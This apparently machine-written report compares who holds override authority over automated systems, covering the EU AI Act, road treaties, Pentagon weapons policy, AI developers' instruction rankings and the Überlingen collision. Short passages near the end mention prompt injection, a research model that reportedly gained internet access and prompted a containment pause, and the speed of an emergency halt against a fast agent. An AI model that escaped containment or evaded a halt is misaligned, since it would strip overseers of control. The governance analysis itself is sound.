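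## Who assigns override authority above the single deployment?

Legislators, regulators, employers and manufacturers, rather than operators, usually decide whether to deploy a machine, what its stop button does and who may press it. Their rules differ in who must build the override, who appoints the person who holds it, and who can overrule that person.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets out override duties for "high-risk" systems. Such systems include software that ranks job applicants, scores credit or helps decide who receives public benefits, as well as AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.

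Article 14 applies to the provider, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
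- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The article does not require a person to approve each output. A provider may build some of these measures into the product and leave others to the deployer.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, even when staff follow the instructions.

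Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants. The software company has to make it possible for a recruiter to reject a ranking, and the employer has to choose a recruiter who is able and allowed to do so. A national market surveillance authority sits above both and can order the software company to correct, withdraw or recall the product.

The two articles together cover most of what a person needs to use an override, but they do not protect the recruiter from being penalised for using it. An employer could give the recruiter full authority to reject rankings and then mark the recruiter down for slow work. Such a recruiter arguably lacks the "support" that Article 26 requires, but the Act has no express rule on this. EU data protection law does protect people in a comparable role, by barring companies from dismissing or penalising their data protection officers for doing their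 job.

These duties do not apply yet. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but the EU's legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone it. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is an approval rather than a veto, because the deployer may not act if the reviewers stay silent.

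The benefit depends on the reviewers working "separately". Suppose a system produces 100 false matches and each reviewer wrongly confirms one in ten. If their mistakes are independent, about one false match gets past both. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict, or if both work from the same blurred image, the number could be close to ten. The rule also increases the number of true matches rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of true matches, a single reviewer rejects five in every 100, while two independent reviewers together reject almost ten.

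EU or national law can lift the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where legislators consider it disproportionate. These are some of the areas where a false match can do the most harm.

### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

The Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, separately from the products that companies build with them. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

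This power is far broader than a recruiter's power to reject one ranking, because the Commission could restrict a model that thousands of products depend on, including products whose overseers have had no trouble with it. But the power is much too slow to prevent a particular harmful action. It also has less effect on a model that people have already downloaded, because the Commission can restrict further distribution but cannot turn off existing copies.

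### Road law: from the driver's override to the technical rule

Cars are largely outside these provisions because the EU regulates them through vehicle approval. Two older treaties, the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic and the 1968 Vienna Convention, require drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. Some European governments and lawyers worried that this requirement would prevent automated driving.

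In 2014 a UN working party agreed an amendment to the Vienna Convention, which took effect in 2016. Under the amendment, a system that influences how a vehicle is driven counts as compatible with the driver's duty of control if the driver can override it or switch it off. Smith (2016), in *Controlling Humans and Machines*, finds this striking because it gives drivers a recognised power to disable equipment that may be there to protect them.

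The amendment also exempts systems that comply with international technical regulations for vehicles from having to allow an override, and this exception may matter more than the rule. The treaty would therefore permit an emergency brake that no driver could cancel if the technical regulations did, but the UN regulation on emergency braking currently requires that the driver be able to interrupt it. In practice, the specialists and government delegates who write the technical regulations now decide whether a driver must be able to override such systems, and they can change that requirement without reopening the convention.

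A further amendment to the Vienna Convention, Article 34 *bis*, took effect in July 2022. The Convention requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. The new article lets an automated driving system satisfy that requirement if it complies with the applicable technical regulations and the national law on its operation. The article applies only inside the country whose law permits the system, so a car that is legal without a human driver in one country may still need one after crossing a border.

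National law then has to determine who, if anyone, holds the override. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the vehicle from outside and authorise manoeuvres it proposes. The vehicle's keeper, usually the operating company, must ensure that someone fills this role. In an ordinary car, nobody appoints the override holder, because the driver has the pedals and steering wheel.

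The United States is a party to the Geneva Convention but not to the Vienna Convention, and its states license driverless services themselves. California used this authority over an operating company in October 2023. In San Francisco, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Twenty-two days later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide two days later.

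The suspension came too late to help the pedestrian, but it stopped every driverless Cruise car in California, which no passenger or remote employee could have done.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over weapons

The AI Act does not apply to military systems. The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the U.S. Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

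This standard does not require an operator to approve every attack, or even to be able to stop one. A US government paper of 2018 explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Human judgement can consist of deciding when, where and why to use a weapon that then selects its own targets. This flexibility makes sense because a crew facing a salvo of ballistic missiles cannot consider each one at length. But it also makes it hard for outsiders to show that a given level was inappropriate.

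Under the directive, senior officials apply the standard. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary for research and engineering must approve a covered weapon before formal development can begin. Before the military can field the weapon, the first two must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

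Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, are generally exempt from the review. So are some supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and this exemption seems to cover Patriot. The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process but imposed no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense.

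Outsiders also have difficulty finding out how officials use their authority. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review. Congress has since required an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029, and a law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers. Neither requirement gives Congress a vote on an individual weapon, though it could refuse to fund one.

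### The 2026 revision

On 5 June 2026, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that to keep pace with AI, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary with concerns about the deadline and the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego warned that weaker testing could lead to attacks on American troops, allies and civilians. The letter added that an adversary might deliberately provoke such an incident so that the host country would stop letting American forces use its bases.

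The 90 days ended in early September. The government had still not published a new version by late that month, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua based on Washington Post reporting.

One question for the revision is what counts as a weapon. The 2023 directive covers only weapon systems, so it would presumably exclude the chatbot whose mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship, although its output could have started a fight. CSIS argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions over rewriting them completely. A broader definition would bring more software under senior review, but it could also overwhelm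 the reviewing officials, who might then approve systems too quickly.

Congress may also turn part of the policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill for 2027 would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If it became law, the defense secretary could no longer drop that requirement by revising a directive. But the Pentagon would keep most of its freedom to interpret the phrase, because the draft does not specify what that judgment involves, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

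There is less agreement internationally. 谭 reports that on the last day of UN talks in Geneva in September, American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed from a draft text, including human review of AI-identified targets before a strike. The two countries each brought roughly ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. The text was not binding, and states planned to meet again in November to discuss whether to negotiate a treaty.

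Smith objects to the whole approach because rules about human control assume that only the machine needs restraining, when people also attack the wrong targets. A weapon could, for instance, check a target's location against a map and refuse to fire at a hospital. Smith suggests that a person and a machine could each hold a veto, so that an attack would need both to agree. This would be hard protection, with the usual drawback that a machine could fail to recognise a threat and leave soldiers unable to defend themselves. Directive 3000.09 does not forbid such a veto, but its central standard gives designers no reason to add one.

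### How AI developers rank instructions

The companies that train the models behind chatbots and software agents decide whose instructions the models should follow when instructions conflict. They do this in published documents that describe how they want the models to behave, and no treaty or directive determines the answer.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec ranked instructions in a "chain of command", with OpenAI's fixed rules first, followed by instructions from the business customer that builds a product on the model, and then those from the user. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The first is faithfulness to human intent, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of it. The model is to serve what people value, subject to human oversight and within firm boundaries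 that OpenAI sets, so the company still has the highest authority.

Under Anthropic's current constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should give the most trust to Anthropic, then to the business customer, called the operator, and then to the user. The ranking is not strict. An operator can restrict what Claude does for users or give them more freedom, though never more than the operator has. The operator may not turn Claude against users.

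For example, if an airline instructs its customer service model to discuss only flights, a user who asks for help with a tax return will not get it. The model should still say that it cannot help, so that the user can look elsewhere. If the airline instructs the model to lie to passengers about their refund rights, the model should refuse, even though the airline ranks above the passengers.

Anthropic has more authority to stop Claude than to direct it. Claude may refuse Anthropic's requests if they are seriously unethical. But if Anthropic, through its legitimate processes, wants to stop an action or pause the model, Claude should comply, though it may express disagreement. Anthropic explains in *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) that current models should not undermine human oversight because they may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values.

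Surapani and colleagues begin their layers of authority over software agents with the human user, whom they treat as the source of legitimate authority. They leave out the company that trained the model, which OpenAI and Anthropic both place first. Their ordering traces on whose behalf an agent acts, while the OpenAI and Anthropic orderings determine whose instructions take precedence. A business that relied only on the first kind could overlook the model's developer, which can change overnight how the business's agent behaves.

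Unlike a brake pedal, these rankings work only if the model has learned through training to follow them. Prompt injection is an attempt to get around that training. A developer therefore also needs a way to stop a model without relying on its cooperation.

### OpenAI's central halt system

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds after someone orders a halt. The company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment.

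Thirty-five seconds is fast for an organisation, but an agent that takes one action every two seconds could take 17 more in that time. The halt also cannot recall anything the agent has already sent. It is therefore most useful when combined with containment, which limits what the agent can do before it stops.

The 35 seconds are counted from the order to halt, so they exclude the time people need to notice a problem and agree that it justifies a halt. A company under commercial pressure may hesitate to agree. OpenAI both builds the halt system and decides when to use it, whereas a carmaker needs an outside authority's approval before it can sell a car. OpenAI has introduced one internal review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release, but the reviewers work for OpenAI.

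### The rules compared

| Deployment | Who must build the override | Who appoints its holder | Who can act above the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI system in the EU (duties postponed) | The provider, with some measures left to the deployer | The deployer | The deployer's managers, the provider and market surveillance authorities |
| Car with a driver | The carmaker, as technical regulations require | Nobody: the driver holds it by driving | The approval authority and those who write the regulations |
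| Driverless car in Germany | The manufacturer | The vehicle's keeper | The authorities that approve the vehicle and the area where it operates |
| US autonomous weapon | The Pentagon and its contractors, at an "appropriate" level | Military commanders | Higher commanders, senior officials and the president; Congress through laws and funding |
| Chatbot or software agent | The developer, largely by its own choice | The business customer, within the developer's limits | The developer and, in the EU, the Commission |

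In the last row, unlike the others, the same company builds the override, sets its limits and can overrule everyone who uses the model. Outside the EU, that company may have no regulator with the power to restrict its model. Road and weapons rules, by contrast, separate the builder from the official who approves the design, although the Pentagon keeps both roles within one department.

### Decision-maker, operator or input

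The people who hold these overrides also have different jobs. The legal scholar Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (ADM stands for automated decision-making), objects to treating "human oversight" as a single thing and distinguishes three legal forms an overseer can take: a *final decision-maker*, a *system operator* and a *supply chain input*. They differ in the overseer's relationship to the organisation that controls the machine and its purposes.

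An official who signs a refusal of benefits after reading a computer's recommendation is plausibly a final decision-maker. In law the decision belongs to the official, who may have to defend it on appeal. A Patriot crew member resembles a system operator, who is responsible for running the machine properly but did not choose its purpose. A hypothetical example of the third form is a group of workers whom a contractor supplies to a bank to check suspicious payments at a fixed price per thousand. The bank buys their judgement as one component of a service, much as it buys computing power.

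The same button gives these people very different amounts of influence. The official can refuse to sign, which stops the case. The contractor's worker can flag a payment, but may never learn what the bank did about it and has no contact with anyone who could change the software. Yet if the worker misses a fraud, the bank can say that a person had checked the payment.

Goldenfein argues that organisations can use oversight rules to balance compliance, efficiency and liability, including by putting a person in a position to take the blame. In support, he cites studies that, on his reading, consistently find that human oversight does not improve a system's performance. That reading is somewhat too strong, because a minority of American judges improved on their algorithm by overriding it. But most of the judges did worse, so a legislator cannot assume that adding a reviewer will improve decisions.

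### Why a person's presence is not enough

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in a report of 14 September 2026. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes its finding that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" to count as meaningful involvement. The committee, which was considering automated decisions about people, wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form their own view, not one simply shaped by the system's output.

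When an organisation makes a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement, UK data protection law gives that person extra safeguards, including the right to contest it. If any human involvement counted as meaningful, an organisation could avoid those safeguards by having someone click "confirm".

Crick, chief scientific adviser at a UK government department but writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on their judgement in the time available. He cites Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green argued that these policies often rely on people to do things that evidence suggests they cannot do reliably, and that the policies can make a flawed system look safer than it is.

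Crick proposes three tests of human involvement: controllability, authority and contestability. The first two concern the person operating the system, while contestability concerns the person affected by the decision, who may not know that AI played any part in it. An applicant who has been refused a benefit can't veto the decision or stop the system, but may be able to appeal to someone who can reverse the refusal. An appeal comes too late to be an override in the sense used for a brake or a missile. It can still correct a decision that the official with the override let stand, provided the applicant learns enough about the decision to challenge it.

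The committee also recommended changes above the level of any single reviewer, including an AI bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent oversight body with statutory powers. Developers would have to submit powerful models for evaluation, and the law would prohibit very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including those able to evade human control. The deadline for the government to respond to these recommendations has passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

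## How does the override in one deployment relate to authority in the whole structure?

A doctor's power to reject a computer's drug order depends on the hospital that wrote the policy, the firm that supplied the program and the regulator that allowed it onto the market. Researchers disagree about whether to analyse such a structure by building up from pairs of people and machines or by starting with the organisations around them. Economists add that the person with the right to decide is often not the one who actually decides.

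### Building up from pairs

Simmler and Frischknecht, who classified machines by automation and autonomy, hold that analysing any larger system implies analysing the human-machine pairs inside it. A practical example supports their view. A hospital's ban on automatic ordering has no effect until somebody changes a setting or rejects an order. Both acts take place between a person and a machine, so an account of the hospital that left them out could not explain how the ban prevents a dose.

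But an analyst could describe every pair correctly and still miss how the pairs affect one another. On 6 May 2010, many automated trading programs, together with other factors, caused a stock market "flash crash". A trader who could switch off one program had a working override over it but almost no influence on the crash. Flemisch and colleagues use the crash as an example of insufficient control, and argue that complex systems made of other systems have effects that nobody can predict from the characteristics of the parts.

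### Control from outside the pair

Flemisch and colleagues use the term *meta-system* for everything that surrounds a human-machine pair. Its innermost part consists of the people who develop and evaluate the machine, along with their equipment. These people decide in advance what the machine can and may do. After an accident, they judge what happened and use what they learned in the next design. Organisations and whole societies form the outer parts of the meta-system. On this view, the authority that a driver and an emergency brake have over each other comes from outside the car.

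The outer layers can exercise *direct control* while the machine is operating. Flemisch and colleagues give the example of a president in the White House Situation Room, who can abort a raid on the other side of the world. More often, the outer layers exercise *indirect control*, which they set up beforehand. Societies and organisations write rules of engagement, soldiers learn them or engineers build them into computers, and a court may later examine how people applied them. Flemisch and colleagues warn that indirect control weakens with time and complexity, until most people would no longer call it control.

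In *Engineering a Safer World*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2011) turns a similar picture into a method. She describes a *safety control structure*, a hierarchy in which each level limits what the level below may do. Commands go down and feedback comes up. For emergency braking in the United States, Congress directs the regulator, the regulator writes rules for carmakers, and the carmaker's software applies the brakes. As feedback, dealers report faults to the carmaker, drivers complain to the regulator, and the regulator gives Congress crash statistics. Each party acts on its understanding of the level below, and that understanding goes out of date if the feedback stops. The French authorities added a feedback channel when they opened an online form for drivers whose cars had braked for no apparent reason.

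In such a structure, an accident can happen while every component works as designed. Somebody may fail to give a necessary command, give a harmful one, or give the right one too late, and two controllers may give conflicting commands. The trade magazine Control quotes Leveson as saying that accidents increasingly occur "even though nothing failed". *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, a set of slides on the method, therefore calls for safety requirements at every level, including management. Leveson applies the method to a friendly-fire accident, tracing the failures from the pilots through the crew of a radar aircraft to the commanders above them.

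A diagram of this kind shows who is supposed to control whom, but the people at the top may have little influence on what happens at the bottom.

### Formal authority and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a subordinate looks for a good project and proposes it to a superior, who has formal authority and can always say no. The superior may also investigate the options. If the superior finds out which option is best, they choose it, whatever the subordinate has proposed. Otherwise, they approve the proposal, because picking another option blindly could be much worse.

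Let *E* be the probability that the superior becomes informed and *e* the probability that the subordinate does. The subordinate has real authority when the superior is uninformed and the subordinate is informed, which happens with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. Suppose *E* is 20% and *e* is 90%. The superior has real authority in 20% of cases and the subordinate in 72%, and in the other 8% neither knows enough to act. If a heavier workload cuts *E* to 5%, the subordinate's share rises to 85.5%, although nobody has changed the rules.

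This matters more when the superior's and subordinate's aims are further apart. Suppose the superior gains 100 from the best project and 80 from the one the subordinate prefers. The fall in *E* then reduces the superior's expected gain from 77.6 to 73.4, which may be acceptable in return for less checking. If the subordinate's choice is worth only 30 to the superior, the expected gain falls from 41.6 to about 30.7.

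Urgency has the same effect as overload, because a superior with little time checks a proposal only briefly and is more likely to approve it. Many people who approve a machine's proposals are in this position. The machine has processed the data, but the person has only a few seconds to decide, and rejecting the proposal means choosing an alternative with less information than the machine had.

In the model, the main benefit of giving up control is that the subordinate takes more initiative. A subordinate whose superior checks everything has less reason to look for good projects if the superior will probably choose different ones. This benefit does not carry over to machines, because checking a program's work does not reduce its effort. An organisation that stops checking a program therefore saves time but gains no initiative.

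Aghion and Tirole also note an exception that helps reviewers. An uninformed superior may be able to refuse every proposal until the subordinate shows that it isn't harmful. A doctor who cannot tell whether a recommended drug is the best choice can still refuse any order that comes without an allergy check. This works only if refusing is safe, so it would not help a Patriot crew facing a real missile.

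In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) apply the distinction to research teams that include AI. They assign authority separately for each action, such as approving an experiment, stopping it or giving the work to someone else. An AI "critic" may find a serious flaw but have no authority to stop the work. Another program may have no authority to approve anything but still shape the decision by selecting the hypotheses that the scientists see.

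Guy Boy and Gudela Grote, who have studied authority in air traffic management, say that having authority means both being in control and being accountable to somebody for the result. An organisation that automates a task can separate the two, for example by moving control into software while a controller on the ground remains accountable for the outcome. Aghion and Tirole's model would show that the controller had lost real authority, but not who would take the blame.

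### A task layer and an oversight layer

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the human-machine pair and its surroundings as two layers. The *task layer* contains the work, the AI system, any people who use it and the rules they work under. The *oversight layer* contains the people who monitor that work and intervene in it, along with their own tools and rules.

In their main example, an AI tool marks possible bleeding on brain scans. The tool and the radiologist who reads the scans are in the task layer. Oversight then happens at different speeds:

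- In *real-time oversight*, a radiologist corrects the tool's report on one patient.
- In *systemic oversight*, a developer notices over many patients that the tool is getting worse, and retrains it.
- In *compliance oversight*, an officer of the hospital enforces legal and contractual duties, and may demand retraining.

The layers consist of roles, so the same radiologist can use the tool in the task layer and overrule it in the oversight layer. A radiologist who keeps finding the same error can correct each report but has to alert someone else to get the tool repaired. Gaube and colleagues cite recent work by Grote and others for the view that effective oversight often has to be spread over several people and organisations.

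They tried out a template based on the framework in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Using it in the hiring case, they found that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This is useful, but four worked examples cannot show that organisations using the template catch more errors. The framework defines oversight as a human activity, so it has no obvious place for a machine with authority to overrule a person.

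### Listing rights and checking them

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems*, come closer to a method for linking the levels. They study software that schedules work, for instance on factory machines, and separate *technical authority* (which component determines the schedule) from the organisation's rights to specify the problem, release a schedule, intervene and manage the system over its life. Drawing on Aghion and Tirole, they propose that each right should go to people who have the relevant information and answer for the consequences. They expect this to help only if those people can coordinate in time and undo mistakes. The factories and companies they reviewed allocate the rights differently, but nobody has measured which allocation works best.

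Their list needs two changes to cover overrides in general. It should include the power to block somebody else's intervention, and it should separate withdrawing an actor's authority from changing the system. An analyst can then record, for every actor inside or outside the organisation, whether that actor may:

- specify what the system is for and what it must not do;
- approve its release;
- intervene by veto, takeover or stop;
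- block an intervention by another actor;
- revoke another actor's authority;
- change the system or the rules for using it.

The analyst next checks whether each actor has the means, information and time to use each right. Finally, the analyst compares the actors. If two of them may intervene in the same action, there must be a rule for which one prevails, and both must know the rule.

### The collision at Überlingen

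The mid-air collision near Überlingen, in southern Germany, in July 2002 illustrates this comparison. A Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet. One controller in Zurich, employed by the Swiss company Skyguide, was responsible for both. Each aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system that gives the crews of converging aircraft coordinated instructions to climb or descend, called *resolution advisories*.

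The times below come from BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), except for the time of the controller's first instruction, which comes from AINonline's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008).

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 44 | The controller instructs the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS issues a "descend" advisory to the Boeing; the Tupolev's is to climb |
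| 34 | The Boeing crew switch off the autopilot and begin to descend |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew report their descent to Zurich |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out the advisory to climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew kept descending. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

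The controller's instruction was late, but it would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing had stayed level. The Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet by the time of the collision, so the Boeing would have passed slightly more than the standard 1,000 feet above it. The TCAS advisories would also have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed them.

| | Tupolev follows the controller and descends | Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs |
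|---|---|---|
| Boeing has no instruction from the controller and stays level | The Tupolev passes below | The Tupolev passes above |
| Boeing follows TCAS and descends | Both descend and collide | The Tupolev passes above |

Only one of the four combinations was dangerous, and no one could see it by studying a single pair. The Boeing crew and their TCAS worked together as the designers intended. The Tupolev's TCAS gave sound advice, and its crew were able to reject it, as crews must be with an advisory system. The controller found a conflict on radar and gave an instruction that would have resolved it, though too late to keep the required distance. An analyst who studied these pairs separately would find a controller who acted late and a crew that disregarded an advisory. The analyst would miss that these choices were so dangerous together because the two sources of instructions were not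 linked and the crews had no common rule for choosing between them.

Applying the list of rights to everyone involved brings this out.

| Actor | Main rights | Means | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tupolev crew | Intervene: fly the aircraft and reject an advisory | Working controls | Opposite instructions and unclear rules | 36 seconds to choose |
| Boeing crew | The same | Working controls | An advisory, with no instruction from the controller against it | 36 seconds |
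| Zurich controller | Intervene: instruct either crew | A radio, but no main telephone line or visual conflict alert | No display of the advisories | First instruction after 90-second limit had passed |
| Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany | None over these aircraft | A telephone line to Zurich that did not connect | A conflict alert on their own screens | About two minutes |
| Skyguide's managers | Specify staffing; revoke a controller's duties | Rosters and supervision | A long-standing habit of leaving one controller alone at night | Years |
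| National authorities and TCAS makers | Specify, release and change equipment and procedures | Approvals, manuals and updates | Differing readings of the international rules | Years |
| ICAO, the UN aviation agency | Change the international rules | Amendments | No formal Japanese report on a similar near-collision until 11 days after the accident | 17 months since that near-collision |

No party in the table had the right to block an intervention. The controller could not cancel a TCAS advisory, and TCAS could not prevent the controller from contradicting it, so the outcome depended on which instruction each crew chose to obey.

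According to AINonline, controllers had to keep aircraft seven nautical miles apart instead of five while the alert was out of service, so this controller should have acted at least 90 seconds before the crash. Until two minutes before the crash, the controller had been trying to reach another airport on a reserve telephone line. A colleague had gone to rest, a practice the company's management had tolerated for years.

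The Karlsruhe controllers saw the danger in time but had no radio contact with either crew. Aghion and Tirole's theory concerns the reverse case, in which people have the right to decide but lack information. The controllers had the information but neither the right to decide nor a working means of intervening, so they had no real authority either.

*Final Report*, which reviewed the investigation for the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol, points out that the BFU concentrated on how crews respond to TCAS when a controller disagrees. The reviewers drew up a more detailed timeline to examine what shaped the controller's dealings with the crews and with neighbouring centres. Where investigators draw a system's boundary affects which faults they find.

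### The rule that followed

Before the collision, pilots could find different answers about whether to obey TCAS or the controller, depending on which source they consulted. Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (2012) says that American rules put TCAS first, while international rules did not address the conflict. A guide for pilots called TCAS a "back-up" to air traffic control, which could be read as putting the controller first, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* adds that regulators and equipment makers had drawn different procedures from the ambiguous ICAO text. Within two weeks of the crash, DW's *Air Traffic Review Exposes Fatal Flaws* (2002) reported that the Russian pilot may have been following different rules from those in the rest of Europe.

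There had been a warning in January 2001, when a trainee controller in Japan gave one of two converging airliners an instruction that conflicted with its TCAS advisory. The aircraft, with 677 people on board, missed each other by about 35 feet, by Albright's account, and 11 people were seriously hurt. Japan did not publish its report and ask ICAO to settle the matter until July 2002. In Leveson's terms, feedback from the cockpit took almost a year and a half to reach the people who could change the command.

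BFU also asked for a clear rule, and in November 2003 ICAO adopted one. A resolution advisory now takes precedence over an instruction from air traffic control. Pilots may depart from the advisory only if following it would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew has reported an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

A rule that put the controller first would not have prevented this collision, because the Boeing crew had no instruction from the controller and would still have followed TCAS and descended into the Tupolev's path. In the passage that *Investigation Report May 2004* reproduces, BFU argues that TCAS should come first because a crew who stopped to check with the controller might have too little time left for the manoeuvre, and because TCAS makes sense only if crews everywhere comply. FlightGlobal quotes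 BFU's description of the system as "a last line of defence". A controller can separate aircraft much earlier and with a wider view of the traffic, so it makes sense for the controller to have authority until the last half minute and then lose it.

The rule left control of the aircraft with the pilots, who still have to carry out the TCAS advisory and can get it wrong. In a serious incident that Swiss investigators reported on in 2013, one crew first followed its advisories, then obeyed air traffic control instead. The two aircraft came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. A later version of TCAS is better at reversing its advisories when one of the crews does not comply.

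### Can a superior always reverse a decision?

The economists George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy would object to saying that any of these operators has formal authority. In *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999), they argue that only those at the top have it. A boss who lets a subordinate decide can always overturn the decision, so the subordinate is only borrowing the right to decide. Delegation is therefore a promise not to interfere, which the boss keeps only while a reputation for keeping promises is worth more than getting their way this time. They make an exception for a boss who sells the business unit, since a former owner can't overrule it.

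In much office work, a manager can reverse an employee's decision to override a machine. A recruiter might reject a software ranking, for example, and a manager might restore it the next morning. Operators may also distrust a promise of independence, because an employer who praises people for using their override can start to discourage it when business is bad.

The argument fails where the superior cannot act before the decision has taken effect. Skyguide's managers had authority over the controller, but they could not have reversed an instruction within 44 seconds, even if they had been listening. A general can discipline a Patriot crew for firing but cannot bring back the aircraft they hit. In these cases the superior can punish the decision or prevent the next one, but cannot reverse it.

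Aghion and Tirole's model covers the cases in between, where the subordinate acts without asking and the superior can stop the project later at a cost. The superior steps in only if the mistake would cost more than reversing it. A missile strike can't be reversed at any cost, so whoever decided to fire had the final say.

Überlingen raises a further difficulty because no single body was at the top of the structure. The controller worked for a Swiss company, the two crews worked for different airlines, and another firm made the TCAS equipment. ICAO sets standards for its member states but employed none of these people. It could change which instruction would take priority in future, and in that sense Baker, Gibbons and Murphy are right that an operator's authority is on loan. But on the night, the pilots made the final decision, and nobody above them could withdraw their authority to make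 it.

### What a study of one pair leaves out

Most models of automation assume one operator and one machine. In *A framework for describing interaction between human operators*, Lundberg and Johansson (2020) observe that operators in places such as control towers now work with several automated systems at once, some of which do not communicate with each other. This makes it hard to keep track of what each system is doing.

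A person who oversees several machines can be overloaded even if they work well with each machine separately. Suppose one employee assists 20 driverless taxis, each of which needs a minute of help per hour. The employee can easily assist any one taxi, and is busy for only 20 minutes of the hour. But if a power cut stops all 20 at once, the last taxi waits 19 minutes for help. Aghion and Tirole find that a company can benefit from overloading its managers, because subordinates have more reason to show initiative when their manager has no time to interfere. The taxi company would not get this benefit, because less interference does not motivate a taxi.

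Several people may also share the right to override one machine. Suppose three managers can each order a halt, and each would recognise a real emergency 80% of the time, independently of the others. If any one of them can stop the machine, they will stop it in about 99% of emergencies. If all three have to agree, they will stop it in only 51%, but requiring agreement also reduces needless halts. If each manager would wrongly call for a halt in 5% of harmless situations, letting any one of them stop the machine produces a needless halt in about 14% of those situations, while requiring all three to agree almost never does. An analyst who looked only at one manager and the machine would not see which rule applied.

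The supplier may be the hardest party to notice when looking only at the operator and the machine. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, criticises a framework for autonomous weapons that includes only the operator as a human controller. Designers, regulators and society also exert control from a distance, largely by updating the system.

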